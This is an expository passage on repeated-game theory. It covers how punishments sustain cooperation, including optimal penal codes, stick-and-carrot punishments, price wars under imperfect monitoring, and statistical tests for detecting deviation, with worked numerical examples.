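The first equation implies that a producer who shirks loses exactly as much from the punishment as they gained by saving effort. The second implies that the enforcer will accept a loss from punishing up to the value of the cooperation that the punishment preserves in all later rounds.

Adding a second punishment may not deter shirking any better. The other producers could also withhold their effort for one round while the deviator makes amends by working as before, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call repentance. The following table shows the highest effort per producer that can be supported with and without this second punishment, in a group of ten producers and one enforcer with δ = 0.3 and f(x) = √x.

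| Harm done per unit the enforcer spends | Punish once, then cooperate | Punish once and withhold effort for a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 22.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 12.2 |

If eleven producers had no enforcer and all stopped cooperating forever after anyone shirked, they could support an effort of 9, whereas the most efficient effort would be 25.

When the enforcer is effective, adding the second punishment, in which the producers withhold effort, reduces cooperation. The producers' effort benefits both the enforcer and the deviator, so the producers can't withhold it from the deviator alone. Each unit of benefit that the enforcer loses in the next round lowers what the enforcer will spend on punishing by one unit. If a unit of spending does more than one unit of harm to the deviator, withholding effort reduces the enforcer's punishment by more than it adds. If it does less harm than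 that, withholding effort is worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when everyone observes everything, one of these arrangements, or a mixture in which the producers withhold only part of their effort, is always the best possible.

Spreading the enforcer's punishment over several rounds would not help either, even though in the model each extra unit spent within a round does less harm than the one before. A producer still facing punishment would be less willing to work in the meantime. The threat against someone who shirks in every round would also be weaker, because part of each punishment would arrive later.

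In this model, the best punishment phase for a producer lasts a single round, for a different reason than in the dial game. The enforcer's reward is the cooperation that follows, and a longer breakdown would use up that reward. This result depends on the assumption that nobody can be excluded from the benefits. If producers can deny the benefits to the deviator alone, ostracism replaces repentance where enforcers are weak, because it hurts the deviator without hurting the enforcer.

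The case for having an enforcer is stronger when players are patient. An enforcer makes a sacrifice once, to punish, and benefits in every later round, whereas a producer who cooperates under the threat of a general breakdown makes a sacrifice in every round. But a very ineffective enforcer is not worth having, because the group loses the work that player would have done as a producer. In the group of eleven, this happens if even the first unit the enforcer spends does no more than 0.175 units of harm.

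Someone also has to make sure the enforcers do their job. In the basic model, cooperation collapses the first time an enforcer fails to act, which is not how modern policing works. Acemoglu and Wolitzky sketch a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the one below, so cooperation collapses only if every level fails.

A single round of punishment may no longer be optimal when enforcers know less than producers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky construct an example with four producers and two enforcers, who meet in changing groups. A producer who shirks three times in a row in front of the same partner, but with different enforcers, loses that partner's cooperation for good. The enforcer present at the third offence still punishes, unaware that cooperation is about to break down. The producer therefore faces both punishments, which raises the highest possible effort from 493.827 to 493.830.

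## Short and harsh or long and mild

A punishment can reduce a deviator's payoff by the same total in one harsh round or over many mild ones. In the game with C, D and P, a player gains 8 by breaking the agreement to cooperate. With δ at 0.9, the punishment must reduce that player's payoff by at least 8/0.9, or about 8.9, discounted to its first round, and each of these punishments does so.

| Payoff in each punishment round | Loss per round | Rounds needed |
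|---|---|---|
| 1 (both play D) | 1 | 21 |
| −2 (both play P) | 4 | 3 |
| −7 (a hypothetical harsher action) | 9 | 1 |

Deterrence depends on the value of the whole punishment path to the deviator. In the two-player construction, this value was p, the average payoff a player expects when a punishment begins. A lower p deters better, but no equilibrium can push it below the minmax payoff of 0. With an agreed payoff of 2 and a δ of 0.9, the total loss therefore can't exceed 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20. How the players spread that loss over time affects how patient they have to be.

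### One punishment path per player

Folk theorems describe what very patient players can achieve. In the 1980s Abreu asked how much cooperation players can sustain at a given δ. The answer depends on the worst credible punishment.

That punishment could be hard to find, since a strategy may prescribe a different response to every deviation, and to every deviation from every response. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proves that a subgame-perfect simple strategy profile can produce any path of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies can produce. A simple strategy profile for n players has only n + 1 paths: the agreed path and one punishment path for each player. If a single player deviates from any of these paths, play moves to the first round of that player's punishment path. The response depends on who deviated, but not on what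 they did or what happened before.

To see why, take an equilibrium that punishes small offences mildly and large ones harshly. The game that starts in the round after an offence is identical to the original, so it has the same equilibria. With discounting, one of these is the worst for the player who deviated. Suppose the players now respond to every offence by that player with this worst equilibrium. Any deviation that was unprofitable before is still unprofitable, because its consequences are at least as bad. Payoffs on the agreed path don't change, because nobody deviates there.

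A player may also be tempted to leave their own punishment, and if they do, it restarts, as in the two-player construction. Abreu calls the collection of worst paths an optimal penal code. Without discounting, a worst equilibrium may not exist. Under the overtaking criterion, for example, the players in Example 2 could always make a punishment worse by adding another round.

A simple profile is also easy to check. For every player, path and round, it must be true that

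gain from deviating now ≤ δ × (value of staying on the current path from the next round − value of starting one's own punishment),

where the values are discounted sums. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the same test to analyse collusion between algorithms.

Ray uses Abreu's quantity game to compare punishments for a firm that cheats on the agreement to keep output low. The first four rows of the table are Ray's.

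| After firm 1 cheats | Firm 1's payoffs | Lowest workable δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce medium forever | 7 forever | 0.625 |
| Both produce high once, then low | −15, then 10 | 0.6 |
| Firm 1 medium and firm 2 high once, then firm 1 low and firm 2 medium forever | −4, then 3 | 0.571 |
| Firm 1 low and firm 2 high forever | 0 forever | 0.533 |
| Firm 1 medium and firm 2 high once, then both low | −4, then 10 | 0.357 |

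When both firms produce the high amount, the innocent firm must also accept −15. In the third row, the innocent firm gets 5 in the first round and 15 from then on, so only the deviator needs an incentive to go along with the punishment.

The fourth row is the permanent threat from the proof of the Nash folk theorem. That threat failed because firm 2 could abandon it without losing anything. Here, if firm 2 abandons it, firm 2 becomes the target and gets 0 forever. Firm 2 gets 7 per round if it keeps punishing and a single payoff of 15 if it stops, so it keeps punishing if 7 ≥ 15(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 8/15.

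The punishment in the last row requires much less patience than the others. It is worth p = −4(1 − δ) + 10δ to the deviator, who submits whenever p is at least 0. Cheating does not pay if 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + δp, which holds when δ is at least 5/14. No threat could sustain the agreement if δ were below 1/3. The punishment in the third row has the same first round but then leaves firm 1 with 3 per round, in an arrangement that firm 1 is tempted to break. The last row's punishment avoids this problem by returning to the good agreement.

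### One bad round, then the best sustainable play

Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) applies this approach to identical firms that choose how much to produce. If all firms must act alike, even after one has cheated, the harshest credible punishment is one round of very high output followed by the most profitable output that the same threat can sustain. Economists call this a stick-and-carrot punishment.

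Let f(x) be each firm's profit when every firm produces x, and let d(x) be a firm's profit from its best reply when the others produce x. Two equations determine the punishment output x and the agreed output y.

- No gain from leaving the punishment: d(x) − f(x) = δ[f(y) − f(x)]
- No gain from leaving the agreement: d(y) − f(y) = δ[f(y) − f(x)]

The left side of each condition is the one-round gain from deviating. The right side of both is the discounted cost of one round of punishment, so the two gains must be equal. If the firms are patient enough to sustain the output that maximizes their joint profit, y is that output, and the condition for the agreement only has to hold as an inequality (≤).

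For example, suppose two firms each earn 24 minus their total output on every unit they sell. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 6 and earns 72. A firm that cheats produces 9 and earns 81, a gain of 9. In the one-round equilibrium, both produce 8 and earn 64, so Friedman's punishment costs a cheat 8 per round forever. This deters cheating if δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

With a two-phase punishment, both firms produce 10 for one round and earn 40 each. A firm could raise this to 49 by cutting its output to 7, again a gain of 9. Since a round of punishment costs each firm 72 − 40 = 32, both conditions reduce to 32δ ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 0.28. One round of overproduction can therefore sustain the agreement even when the firms are far too impatient for Friedman's permanent punishment to work.

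Less patient firms can still come close to the best joint profit. With δ at 0.2, the equations give a punishment output of about 9.4 and an agreed output of about 6.6, which earns each firm 71.3. Friedman's punishment would sustain a profit of at most 68.8.

More patient firms can make the bad round worse, because they care more about the return to 72.

| δ | Punishment output per firm | Profit in the punishment round | Average payoff p from that round on |
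|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 10 | 40 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.89 | 24 | −576 | 0 |

In each row, p equals d(x), the amount a firm could earn in the punishment round with its best reply. When δ is at least 8/9, p equals the minmax payoff of 0, so no punishment can be harsher. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) points out that at a lower δ, the two-phase punishment is the harshest only among those that treat all firms alike. Punishments that single out the deviator can be harsher, but they are much more difficult to describe. The best sustainable paths that treat firms differently can change a great deal over time, and the firm that earns more at one stage may earn less at another.

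A single bad round is enough because the firms can move the whole loss to the start. In any punishment that treats them alike, however long, they can replace everything after the first round with the best sustainable play and raise first-round output until the path is worth as little as before. Because the other firms now produce more in that round, a firm that refuses to take part earns no more than it would have by refusing under the old path, and usually less. The new path is therefore at least as easy to enforce.

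Similar punishments are optimal in different settings. *Relational Communication* (2019) studies an informed sender and a receiver who makes decisions. The players can punish a deviator as harshly as possible for one period and then resume their best equilibrium. A receiver who deviates must decide without learning anything from the sender. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) find that when players can make voluntary payments to each other, stick-and-carrot punishments are optimal for every discount factor, even in games whose conditions change over time.

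### When a single round cannot be bad enough

In the last row of the table, the price falls 24 below the cost of producing a unit. Abreu's model sets no limit on such losses, but real markets may. A price can't fall below zero, factories have limited capacity, and a regulator may impose a price floor. In *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability*, Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2012) ask whether firms can make up for a limit on losses by punishing for longer.

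Usually they can do so only in part. Let d be the payoff from the best reply to the first round of the harshest available punishment. A player can take d in that round, and again each time the punishment restarts, so p can't be lower than d however long the punishment lasts. With b for the payoff from cheating and v for the agreed payoff, cheating does not pay if (1 − δ)b + δp ≤ v. The lowest δ that any length allows is therefore

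(b − v)/(b − d).

A player can gain more by replying to a milder punishment. This raises d, and adding rounds at the end does not lower d.

Suppose the two firms in the example can produce at most 9 each. At full capacity they earn 54 each, so a single round of punishment costs each firm 18 and deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.5. The best reply to an output of 9 earns 56.25, so the formula gives a minimum δ of 9/(81 − 56.25), or about 0.36. The firms can reach this minimum with two rounds at full capacity and a third at about 6.9 each. With this capacity limit, no punishment that treats the firms alike works at a δ of 0.28, the minimum for a single harsher round.

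According to Billette de Villemeur and colleagues, firms with low production costs can find it harder to collude when the price can't fall below zero, because they lose little in even the worst price war. In their model with linear demand, this limit can matter when there are at least four firms and the firms' products are similar enough.

A 2006 study by Gagné and colleagues found that a price floor for petrol in Quebec made price wars less severe but longer, and left average margins almost unchanged. This is what one would expect if retailers made up for milder punishments by making them longer, but it does not prove that the price wars were punishments.

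### Two ways to reach the lowest discount factor

Making a punishment longer can fully make up for its mildness only if the best reply to it is worth no more than the minmax payoff. P meets this condition because the best reply to it is worth exactly 0. The formula then gives (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, the lowest δ that any threat allows in the game with C, D and P. With three rounds of P, the lowest δ was only slightly higher, at 0.811.

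One way to reach 0.8 is to make the punishment harsher. Suppose a round of mutual P cost each player 8 instead of 2, while the best reply to P was still worth 0. The two conditions for a single round would be:

- Deterrence: δ(2 + 8) ≥ 8, so δ ≥ 0.8.
- Willingness: δ ≥ 8/(8 + 2), so δ ≥ 0.8.

At a δ of 0.8, the punishment is worth 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 2 = 0, exactly the minmax payoff. A loss of 8 works because it equals the gain from cheating, making it as tempting to leave the punishment as to leave the agreement. A loss of 7 would require a δ of 0.889 because the threat would be weaker, while a loss of 10 would require 0.833 because players would be less willing to accept the punishment.

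With the original cost of 2 and a δ of 0.8, no whole number of rounds works. Three rounds leave p at 0.048, slightly too high to deter, and four lower it to −0.36, too low for the players to take part. The players would need about 3.1 rounds. Ray calls this an integer problem and notes that it can return as players become more patient, because a longer punishment may not be credible yet.

A public random draw solves it. After each round of P, the draw ends the punishment with probability e, and otherwise the players play P again. The average payoff at the start of any punishment round is

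p = (1 − δ)(−2) + δ[2e + (1 − e)p].

Setting p to 0 gives e = (1 − δ)/δ. With δ at 0.8, the punishment ends with probability 1/4 after each round and lasts four rounds on average. Both conditions hold exactly:

- A player who cheats gets 10 once and then a punishment worth 0, for an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as by cooperating.
- A player who refuses to play P gets 0 now and then faces a punishment worth 0, the same as by taking part.

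As in the many-player case, a random length is milder than a fixed one with the same average, so the players accept this punishment but would refuse one of exactly four rounds. When δ is 0.8, only one probability of ending the punishment works, because a higher one would make cheating profitable and a lower one would make players refuse to play P.

### When credibility costs nothing

In the Nash folk theorem, the threat to minmax a deviator forever does not have to be credible. A credible punishment deters just as well if it gives the deviator exactly their minmax payoff. In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) show that if, at some δ, each player has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives them exactly their minmax payoff, then subgame-perfect equilibria can deliver every payoff that Nash equilibria can at that δ.

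The proof starts with any Nash equilibrium and keeps its equilibrium path. If a player deviates, play switches to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives that player the minmax payoff. The original threat could not have held the player below that payoff, so the player still has no incentive to deviate.

Earlier folk theorems showed only that the difference between the two kinds of equilibrium disappears as δ approaches 1. In the game with C, D and P, it disappears once δ reaches 0.8, because the random ending can then hold both players to 0. In Example 2, where the endless chain of punishments failed for every δ below 1, the two sets of payoffs are the same when δ is at least 1/2, because the players can both play D until a draw ends the punishment and then both play C. In the quantity game, the two sets are the same when δ is at least 1/3. The deviator produces the medium amount against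 high output during the punishment, as in the last row of the table, and when δ is 1/3, a draw ends the punishment after each round with probability 0.8.

Fudenberg and Maskin give two sets of conditions under which this happens at some δ below 1. One set requires that a player who minmaxes another still gets more than their own minmax payoff, and that the punishment involves no random choices. The players can then minmax a deviator forever, and switch to minmaxing anyone who stops.

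The other conditions allow punishing to be more painful than being minmaxed. Each player must have some action that pays less than the minmax payoff while being punished. The deviator has to play this action, and the loss offsets the better payoffs that follow, making p exactly 0. In the many-player construction with a permanent bonus, the deviator's p was always above 0. The minmax point must also lie strictly inside the set of feasible payoffs, so that the group can reward the punishers as much as necessary relative to the deviator. A public draw is convenient but unnecessary, since very patient players can fix the length of the punishment and adjust the payoffs that follow it.

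The result concerns payoffs, so many Nash strategies are still not credible, even when a credible alternative gives the same outcome. The result also does not apply to every game, including the one in Example 3, where three players have identical payoffs.

### When the punishment has to fit the deviation

Abreu's argument for ignoring the nature of a deviation assumes that the other players can respond only in the next round. In many situations they can respond within the same round, as when a customer rejects an offer or an established firm fights a new competitor. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) shows that one punishment path per player may then not be enough.

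Their simplest example has two periods and no discounting. In the first, a potential entrant can stay out of a market or enter it with one of two products. The incumbent can fight product M at some cost to itself but can do nothing about product R. In the second period, both firms receive the same payoff, which can be 6, 4 or 2 depending on the equilibrium they play. The following responses keep the entrant out.

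| First period | First-period payoffs (entrant, incumbent) | Second-period payoff for each | Entrant's total | Incumbent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 11 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Enters with M, incumbent fights | 1, 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Enters with M, incumbent gives in | 6, 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Enters with R | 3, 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The incumbent fights product M only because fighting leads to 4 in the second period instead of 2. If entry with R also led to 4, the entrant would choose R and get 7 in total. If both kinds of entry led to 2 whatever the incumbent did, the incumbent would give in to M and the entrant would get 8. So the second-period outcome has to depend on which product the entrant chose.

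The difficulty here arises because the incumbent's reward also benefits the entrant. A different difficulty arises when two players have to resist together but their interests conflict. In another example, one player can either cooperate, which creates 20 per round for the other two to share, or try to bribe them with a total of 10. The bribe succeeds if either of them accepts.

Under a simple penal code, the two can expect at most 10 each per round after refusing, because their shares can't depend on the bribe. Either might be offered the whole 10, so both refuse only if 10(1 − δ) ≤ 10δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If the player with the larger bribe gets a larger share of the 20 afterwards, only the total bribe matters, and the condition becomes 10(1 − δ) ≤ 20δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

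Very patient players can ignore these complications, because even a small difference in later payoffs outweighs any gain within a round. Mailath and colleagues argue that economists who study the effect of institutions usually care about less patient players, for whom the order of moves matters.

A third example connects the size of an offence to the length of its punishment. Two partners each invest 1 per round in a project that brings in 4. (The numbers here are chosen for illustration.) Player 1 then offers player 2 a share of the 4, and if player 2 rejects the offer, both lose their investment for that round. With δ at 0.5, the largest offer that any of these strategies can sustain in every round is 2. It requires different responses to different deviations:

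- If player 1 offers at least 1 but less than 2, player 2 accepts, and the partners never invest again.
- If player 1 offers less than 1, player 2 rejects the offer, and the partners return to an offer of 2 in the next round.

Player 2 won't reject an offer only slightly below 2, because a return to the old agreement is not worth the immediate loss, so only the threat of ending the partnership can deter a small cut. That threat won't deter a very low offer, because player 1 could keep almost all of the 4 and then leave. Player 2 has to reject such an offer at once, and will do so only if the partnership continues afterwards. The punishment is therefore permanent for a small cut but lasts a single, costly round for a very low offer. If player 2 had to respond to every low offer in the same way, the partners could sustain an offer of only 1.5.

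## What length costs when punishments really happen

In the constructions so far, players never punish anyone if the strategies work, because they see every deviation, make no mistakes and have no reason to deviate. The length of the threatened punishment therefore doesn't affect their payoffs. In the game with C, D and P, players with a δ of 0.9 get 2 per round whether they threaten three rounds of P or six.

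Longer punishments reduce payoffs more once players can deviate by accident or wrongly conclude that somebody deviated. Each round of P gives both players 4 less than cooperation would. Discounted to the round of the accident, each player loses 9.8 over three rounds and 16.9 over six. Both lengths are credible and deter deliberate deviation, so efficiency is a reason to keep punishments short even when the punishers would be willing to continue.

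### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that agree to restrict output but can't observe how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce their one-round equilibrium quantities for a fixed number of rounds and then restrict output again.

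A simpler textbook version has two sellers of an identical product. They agree to charge the monopoly price and split the monopoly profit Π, so each gets Π/2 per round. With probability α, demand vanishes for a round and neither sells anything. A seller who slightly undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market and earns almost Π. A seller with no sales can't tell whether demand vanished or the other seller cheated. Whenever either seller has no sales, both sell at cost for T rounds, earning nothing, and then return to the monopoly price.

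Let V be the discounted sum of a seller's profits from a round of collusion onwards. If both keep to the agreement,

V = (1 − α)(Π/2 + δV) + αδᵀ⁺¹V.

The last term covers a round without demand, after which the sellers have to wait T rounds before collusion resumes. Solving for V gives

V = (1 − α)(Π/2) / (1 − (1 − α)δ − αδᵀ⁺¹).

A seller who undercuts earns Π if there is demand, but a price war follows in any case. Undercutting is therefore worth (1 − α)Π + δᵀ⁺¹V. It does not pay if this is no more than V, which simplifies to

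2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

The table shows the results when α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9.

| Length of the war (T) | Left side of the condition (at least 1) | Value of collusion (V) | Long-run share of rounds at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | too short to deter | |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.84Π | 17% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 3.62Π | 23% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 3.29Π | 33% |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.84Π | 50% |
| permanent | 1.62 | 2.37Π | 100% |

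A price war must last at least two rounds to deter undercutting, and each further round makes collusion less valuable. If the sellers could see each other's prices, there would be no price wars and collusion would be worth 4.5Π. Two-round wars reduce that value by about 15%. A permanent war reduces it by about 47%, because the first round without demand, which comes after ten rounds on average, ends collusion for good.

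Willingness sets no limit here, because selling at cost is the equilibrium of the one-round game.

When demand vanishes more often, the wars have to be longer. With δ still at 0.9, two rounds are enough if α is 0.2, but the sellers need four rounds at 0.3 and eight at 0.4. At 0.4, wars use up two thirds of the value of collusion. If α is above 0.44, even a permanent war does not deter cheating, because it would probably start soon even if nobody cheated.

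In equilibrium, no firm in these models ever cheats, and all the firms know it. They still fight price wars when demand drops because, as Green and Porter explain, if firms ignored low prices, each would gain by overproducing and the agreement would fail. Recurring wars therefore help a stable cartel survive in this model. Economists had often taken price wars as a sign that a cartel was collapsing, and some had concluded that regulators could leave such markets alone. In the paper's illustration with weekly prices, a war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

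Firms can also lose less to wars by agreeing to restrict output less. In the earlier example with two firms and a joint-profit-maximizing output of 6 each, a firm earns 72 by complying and can gain 9 by cheating. If they agree on 7 each, they earn 70, but cheating gains only 2.25, so they can deter it with shorter or less frequent wars. Green and Porter cite Porter's result that a cartel of identical firms does best to give up some profit in normal times for this reason.

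### Rare and harsh, or frequent and mild

The shortest workable war is the best in the table only because every round without sales starts a war. If the sellers instead let a public random draw decide whether to fight, they can choose a longer war and start it less often.

| Length of the war | Chance that a round without sales starts it | Value of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 4.0Π |
| 5 | 34% | 4.0Π |
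| permanent | 14% | 4.0Π |

All three do equally well, and better than the 3.84Π from two-round wars that are certain to happen. A seller who undercuts gains Π/2 if there is demand, so a round without sales has to cost each seller an expected Π/2 in later profits. A two-round war that is certain to happen costs 0.66Π, which is more than necessary. With the draw, the sellers can lower the expected cost to exactly Π/2 for any war length of at least two rounds.

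This tie between lengths disappears when some signals are better evidence of cheating than others. Take a market in which honest firms see a fairly low price in 10% of rounds and a very low price in 1%. If one firm cheats, these probabilities rise to 20% and 11%. (The numbers are chosen for illustration.) The firms could respond in two ways:

- They fight only after a very low price. Cheating then raises the chance of war by 10 percentage points, so a war has to cost each firm ten times the gain from cheating. Honest firms fight in 1% of rounds, at an average cost of 0.1 times that gain per round.
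- They fight after any low price. Cheating raises the chance of war by 20 points, so a war needs to cost only five times the gain. But honest firms now fight in 11% of rounds, at an average cost of 0.55 times the gain.

The harsher price war wastes less because firms reserve it for the signal that best distinguishes cheating from bad luck. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010) quotes a survey by David Pearce, which says Porter found that the best trigger strategy is often to return permanently to the one-round equilibrium. A longer punishment allows a lower trigger price, so firms start price wars less often.

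Trigger strategies limit how harsh a price war can be, since firms never do worse than the one-round equilibrium. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) removed this limit and looked for the best equilibrium that treats all firms alike. They found one that needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. Firms begin with the low output, which starts the best equilibrium. If the price falls in one set, they produce the low output again. Otherwise they switch to the high output, which starts the worst equilibrium. The price in each later round again determines which of the two outputs they produce next.

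Such a punishment has no fixed length. When firms compete on quantity, it is again a stick-and-carrot punishment, but firms can't see one another's output, so they must rely on a sufficiently low price as evidence that everyone took part. If the price is too high, somebody may have held back, and the punishment continues. This resembles the restart rule, except that bad luck can also prolong the punishment. Firms' willingness to take part matters again, because they now have to produce more than their best reply.

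According to Pearce's survey, the reason to use only the two extremes is that a milder punishment would have to follow a larger set of prices to deter equally well, and the added prices would be weaker evidence of cheating. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) extends this "bang-bang" property to a wider class of games. It treats each round as a one-round game in which players receive a payoff now and the promise of an equilibrium payoff later. A bounded set of payoffs is called self-generating if every payoff in it can arise in this way using only promises from the same set. All payoffs in such a set are equilibrium payoffs.

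### Losses that patience does not remove

In the two-seller model, wars reduce a seller's average payoff by at least αΠ/2, however patient the sellers are. This is because a round without sales happens with probability α even if both sellers are honest, and it has to cost each of them at least Π/2. If α is 0.1, the average payoff can't exceed 0.40Π in any equilibrium that treats the sellers alike, compared with 0.45Π if no wars were necessary.

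*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a game in which unequal treatment doesn't help either. Two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂, and neither can observe the other's. Their project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, up to a maximum of 1. Each partner gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus q times the square of their own effort.

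With q at 2.8, the one-round equilibrium is an effort of 0.18 each, which gives each partner an expected payoff of 0.268. They would do best with an effort of 0.357 each, for an expected payoff of 0.357. But if a partner works slightly harder at that point, the extra effort lowers their payoff by twice as much as the higher chance of success raises it. For partners to choose that effort, a failure would have to lower each one's payoff from later rounds by 1, measured in current payoffs.

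The project fails 29% of the time even when both partners choose the efficient effort. Punishing every failure would therefore lower each partner's payoff by about 0.286 per round, to 0.071, which is less than if they had never tried to cooperate. Patience makes it easier to threaten a future loss of 1, but it doesn't change the size of the loss required or how often the project fails.

The partners can do better by working harder than is efficient. If each chooses an effort of 1/2, the project always succeeds, so a failure means that somebody shirked. They can threaten to return to the one-round equilibrium forever after any failure, and if they are patient, they never have to carry out the threat. Each then gets 1 − q/4, or 0.30. Radner and colleagues prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the partners a higher average payoff for any δ below 1. For q between about 2.79 and 3, the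 partners' combined payoff is lower than in any efficient outcome, however that outcome divides the payoffs.

If the partners didn't discount at all, they could achieve full efficiency. As in Example 2, the result without discounting is a poor guide to what very patient players can do.

Players can sometimes do better by using information that the others don't have. *Private Strategy and Efficiency* studies a version of the partnership with a discrete set of efforts and constructs an equilibrium in which each partner's behaviour depends on their own past effort as well as on the project's results. The partners do better than in the best symmetric equilibrium that uses only public information, where payoffs are known to stay below the efficient level.

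### Moving payoffs instead of destroying them

A price war hurts all the players, so starting one over a false alarm destroys value. If players can tell who probably deviated, they can instead penalize that player and give the proceeds to the others.

For example, suppose each of two firms triggers a suspicious sign in 10% of rounds when both comply. If one firm cheats, its sign appears in 30% of rounds, and the other firm's sign is unaffected. Cheating gains 1, so a suspicious sign has to cost the suspected firm 5. If the punishment is a war that costs both firms 5, and the two signs never coincide, they fight in 20% of rounds and each loses 1 per round on average. If the suspected firm instead pays 5 to the other, each honest firm pays 0.5 per round on average and receives 0.5. This deters cheating equally well, but false alarms no longer reduce the firms' combined payoff.

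Instead of paying money, firms can let the other side have a larger market share for some time, provided total profit stays the same. Some price-fixing cartels, including those in citric acid and sodium gluconate, used sales between member firms as transfers.

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin published a folk theorem based on this idea in 1994. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, describe its main condition as the "statistical identification" of a deviator. Roughly, one player's deviation must produce a different pattern of signals from another's. Players who are patient enough can then get arbitrarily close to an efficient outcome, even though they never know for certain whether anyone cheated.

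The partnership fails this condition because effort by either partner raises the chance of success equally. A failure is evidence that somebody shirked but not of who did, so a payment from one partner to the other would be as likely to reward the shirker as to punish them. Two possible results are too few to distinguish between the many possible levels of effort. In the cartel models, by contrast, the inefficiency comes from requiring equilibria that treat all firms alike. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, it disappears for very patient firms once asymmetric equilibria are allowed.

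If only one player's actions are hard to observe, it is clear whom to reward or punish. An employer, for instance, can lower an employee's payoff after a failure and raise it after a success, absorbing the difference. Radner and colleagues use this to explain why patient players can come close to efficiency in such relationships but not in the partnership they study. When both partners' actions are hard to observe, each has to receive more than the target payoff after good results. If the target is already efficient, the project doesn't produce enough to give both more.

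In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz study two firms that sell identical goods and compete on quantity. They show that the firms cannot collude, even with transfers or unequal treatment, if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond to it quickly. Quick responses help deter cheating when firms observe each other perfectly, because the cheater gains only briefly. But with noisy information, firms that respond quickly act on very little evidence, so they either miss too much cheating or punish honest firms too often.

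Punishments can also be necessary without noise or mistakes, because a player is supposed to randomize. Suppose a seller meets a new customer in each round. The customer buys if the chance of high quality is at least 1/2, and the seller earns 2 from selling high quality and 3 from selling low quality. If customers could check that she chooses quality by tossing a fair coin, she would earn 2.5 on average. But if they see only the quality she delivered in the past, she will randomize only if delivering low quality lowers her later earnings by 1, the extra amount she earns from it now. Since she delivers low quality half the time, her average falls to 2, the same as if she always delivered high quality. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a long-run player faces a succession of short-run players, even slight discounting lowers the long-run player's highest equilibrium payoff.

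### Testing before punishing

When the evidence is noisy, players can also wait for more of it. Anti-doping authorities similarly track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions when the accumulated data make clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely. Capitaine and colleagues build this kind of test into repeated-game strategies. Their players agree to choose actions at random with certain probabilities but see only the resulting actions, so no single action proves that anyone cheated. They keep testing one another and switch permanently to a one-round Nash equilibrium once a test fails.

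In their "anytime" test, each player's score starts at 1. After every action, the others multiply the score by the player's frequency of choosing that action so far, slightly adjusted for small samples, and divide it by the agreed probability. An honest player's score tends not to grow because the frequencies approach the agreed probabilities. With N players and a tolerated false-alarm probability of γ, punishment begins when any score reaches N/γ. The chance that honest players are ever punished is then at most γ, even over infinitely many rounds.

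If two players should each toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, and γ is 5%, punishment begins at a score of 40. A player who always chooses A reaches this score after nine rounds, while one who chooses A 60% of the time typically needs about 300. Reducing γ to 1% makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, because it raises the required score to 200 and the delays to 12 and about 400 rounds.

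Players must also be more patient when there is a delay. In this construction, δ raised to the power of the expected delay must meet roughly the same threshold that δ itself must meet when players detect deviations immediately. If that threshold is 0.5, δ must be about 0.93 for a delay of nine rounds and about 0.998 for a delay of 300 rounds.

The guarantee covers only players who deviate by choosing the same wrong probabilities in every round. Because the test uses the whole history, a player with a long honest record can start cheating and go unnoticed for a long time. The strategies are therefore only an approximate Nash equilibrium and not subgame perfect. Players can still gain from deviations too small to detect, though Capitaine and colleagues show that these gains are small.

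Their other test divides the game into batches of equal length. At the end of each batch, players compare the frequencies in that batch with the agreed probabilities, and punish if the difference is too large. Each check ignores earlier batches, so players can't use an old record to offset a new deviation, and the test works against every kind of deviation. It is also approximately subgame perfect, except after histories that are unlikely to occur.

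Choosing the length of the batches also involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In a longer batch, an honest player's frequencies are more likely to be close to the agreed ones. But a cheat can go unpunished for longer, for example by playing the most profitable actions first and correcting the frequencies before the batch ends. A more tolerant threshold also reduces false alarms but leaves more room for cheating.

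Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, two players have two actions each, and they accept an approximation error of 0.1. The theorem in *Test-then-Punish* then guarantees success with batches of about 1.1 million rounds and a δ within about six billionths of 1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so shorter batches might also work.

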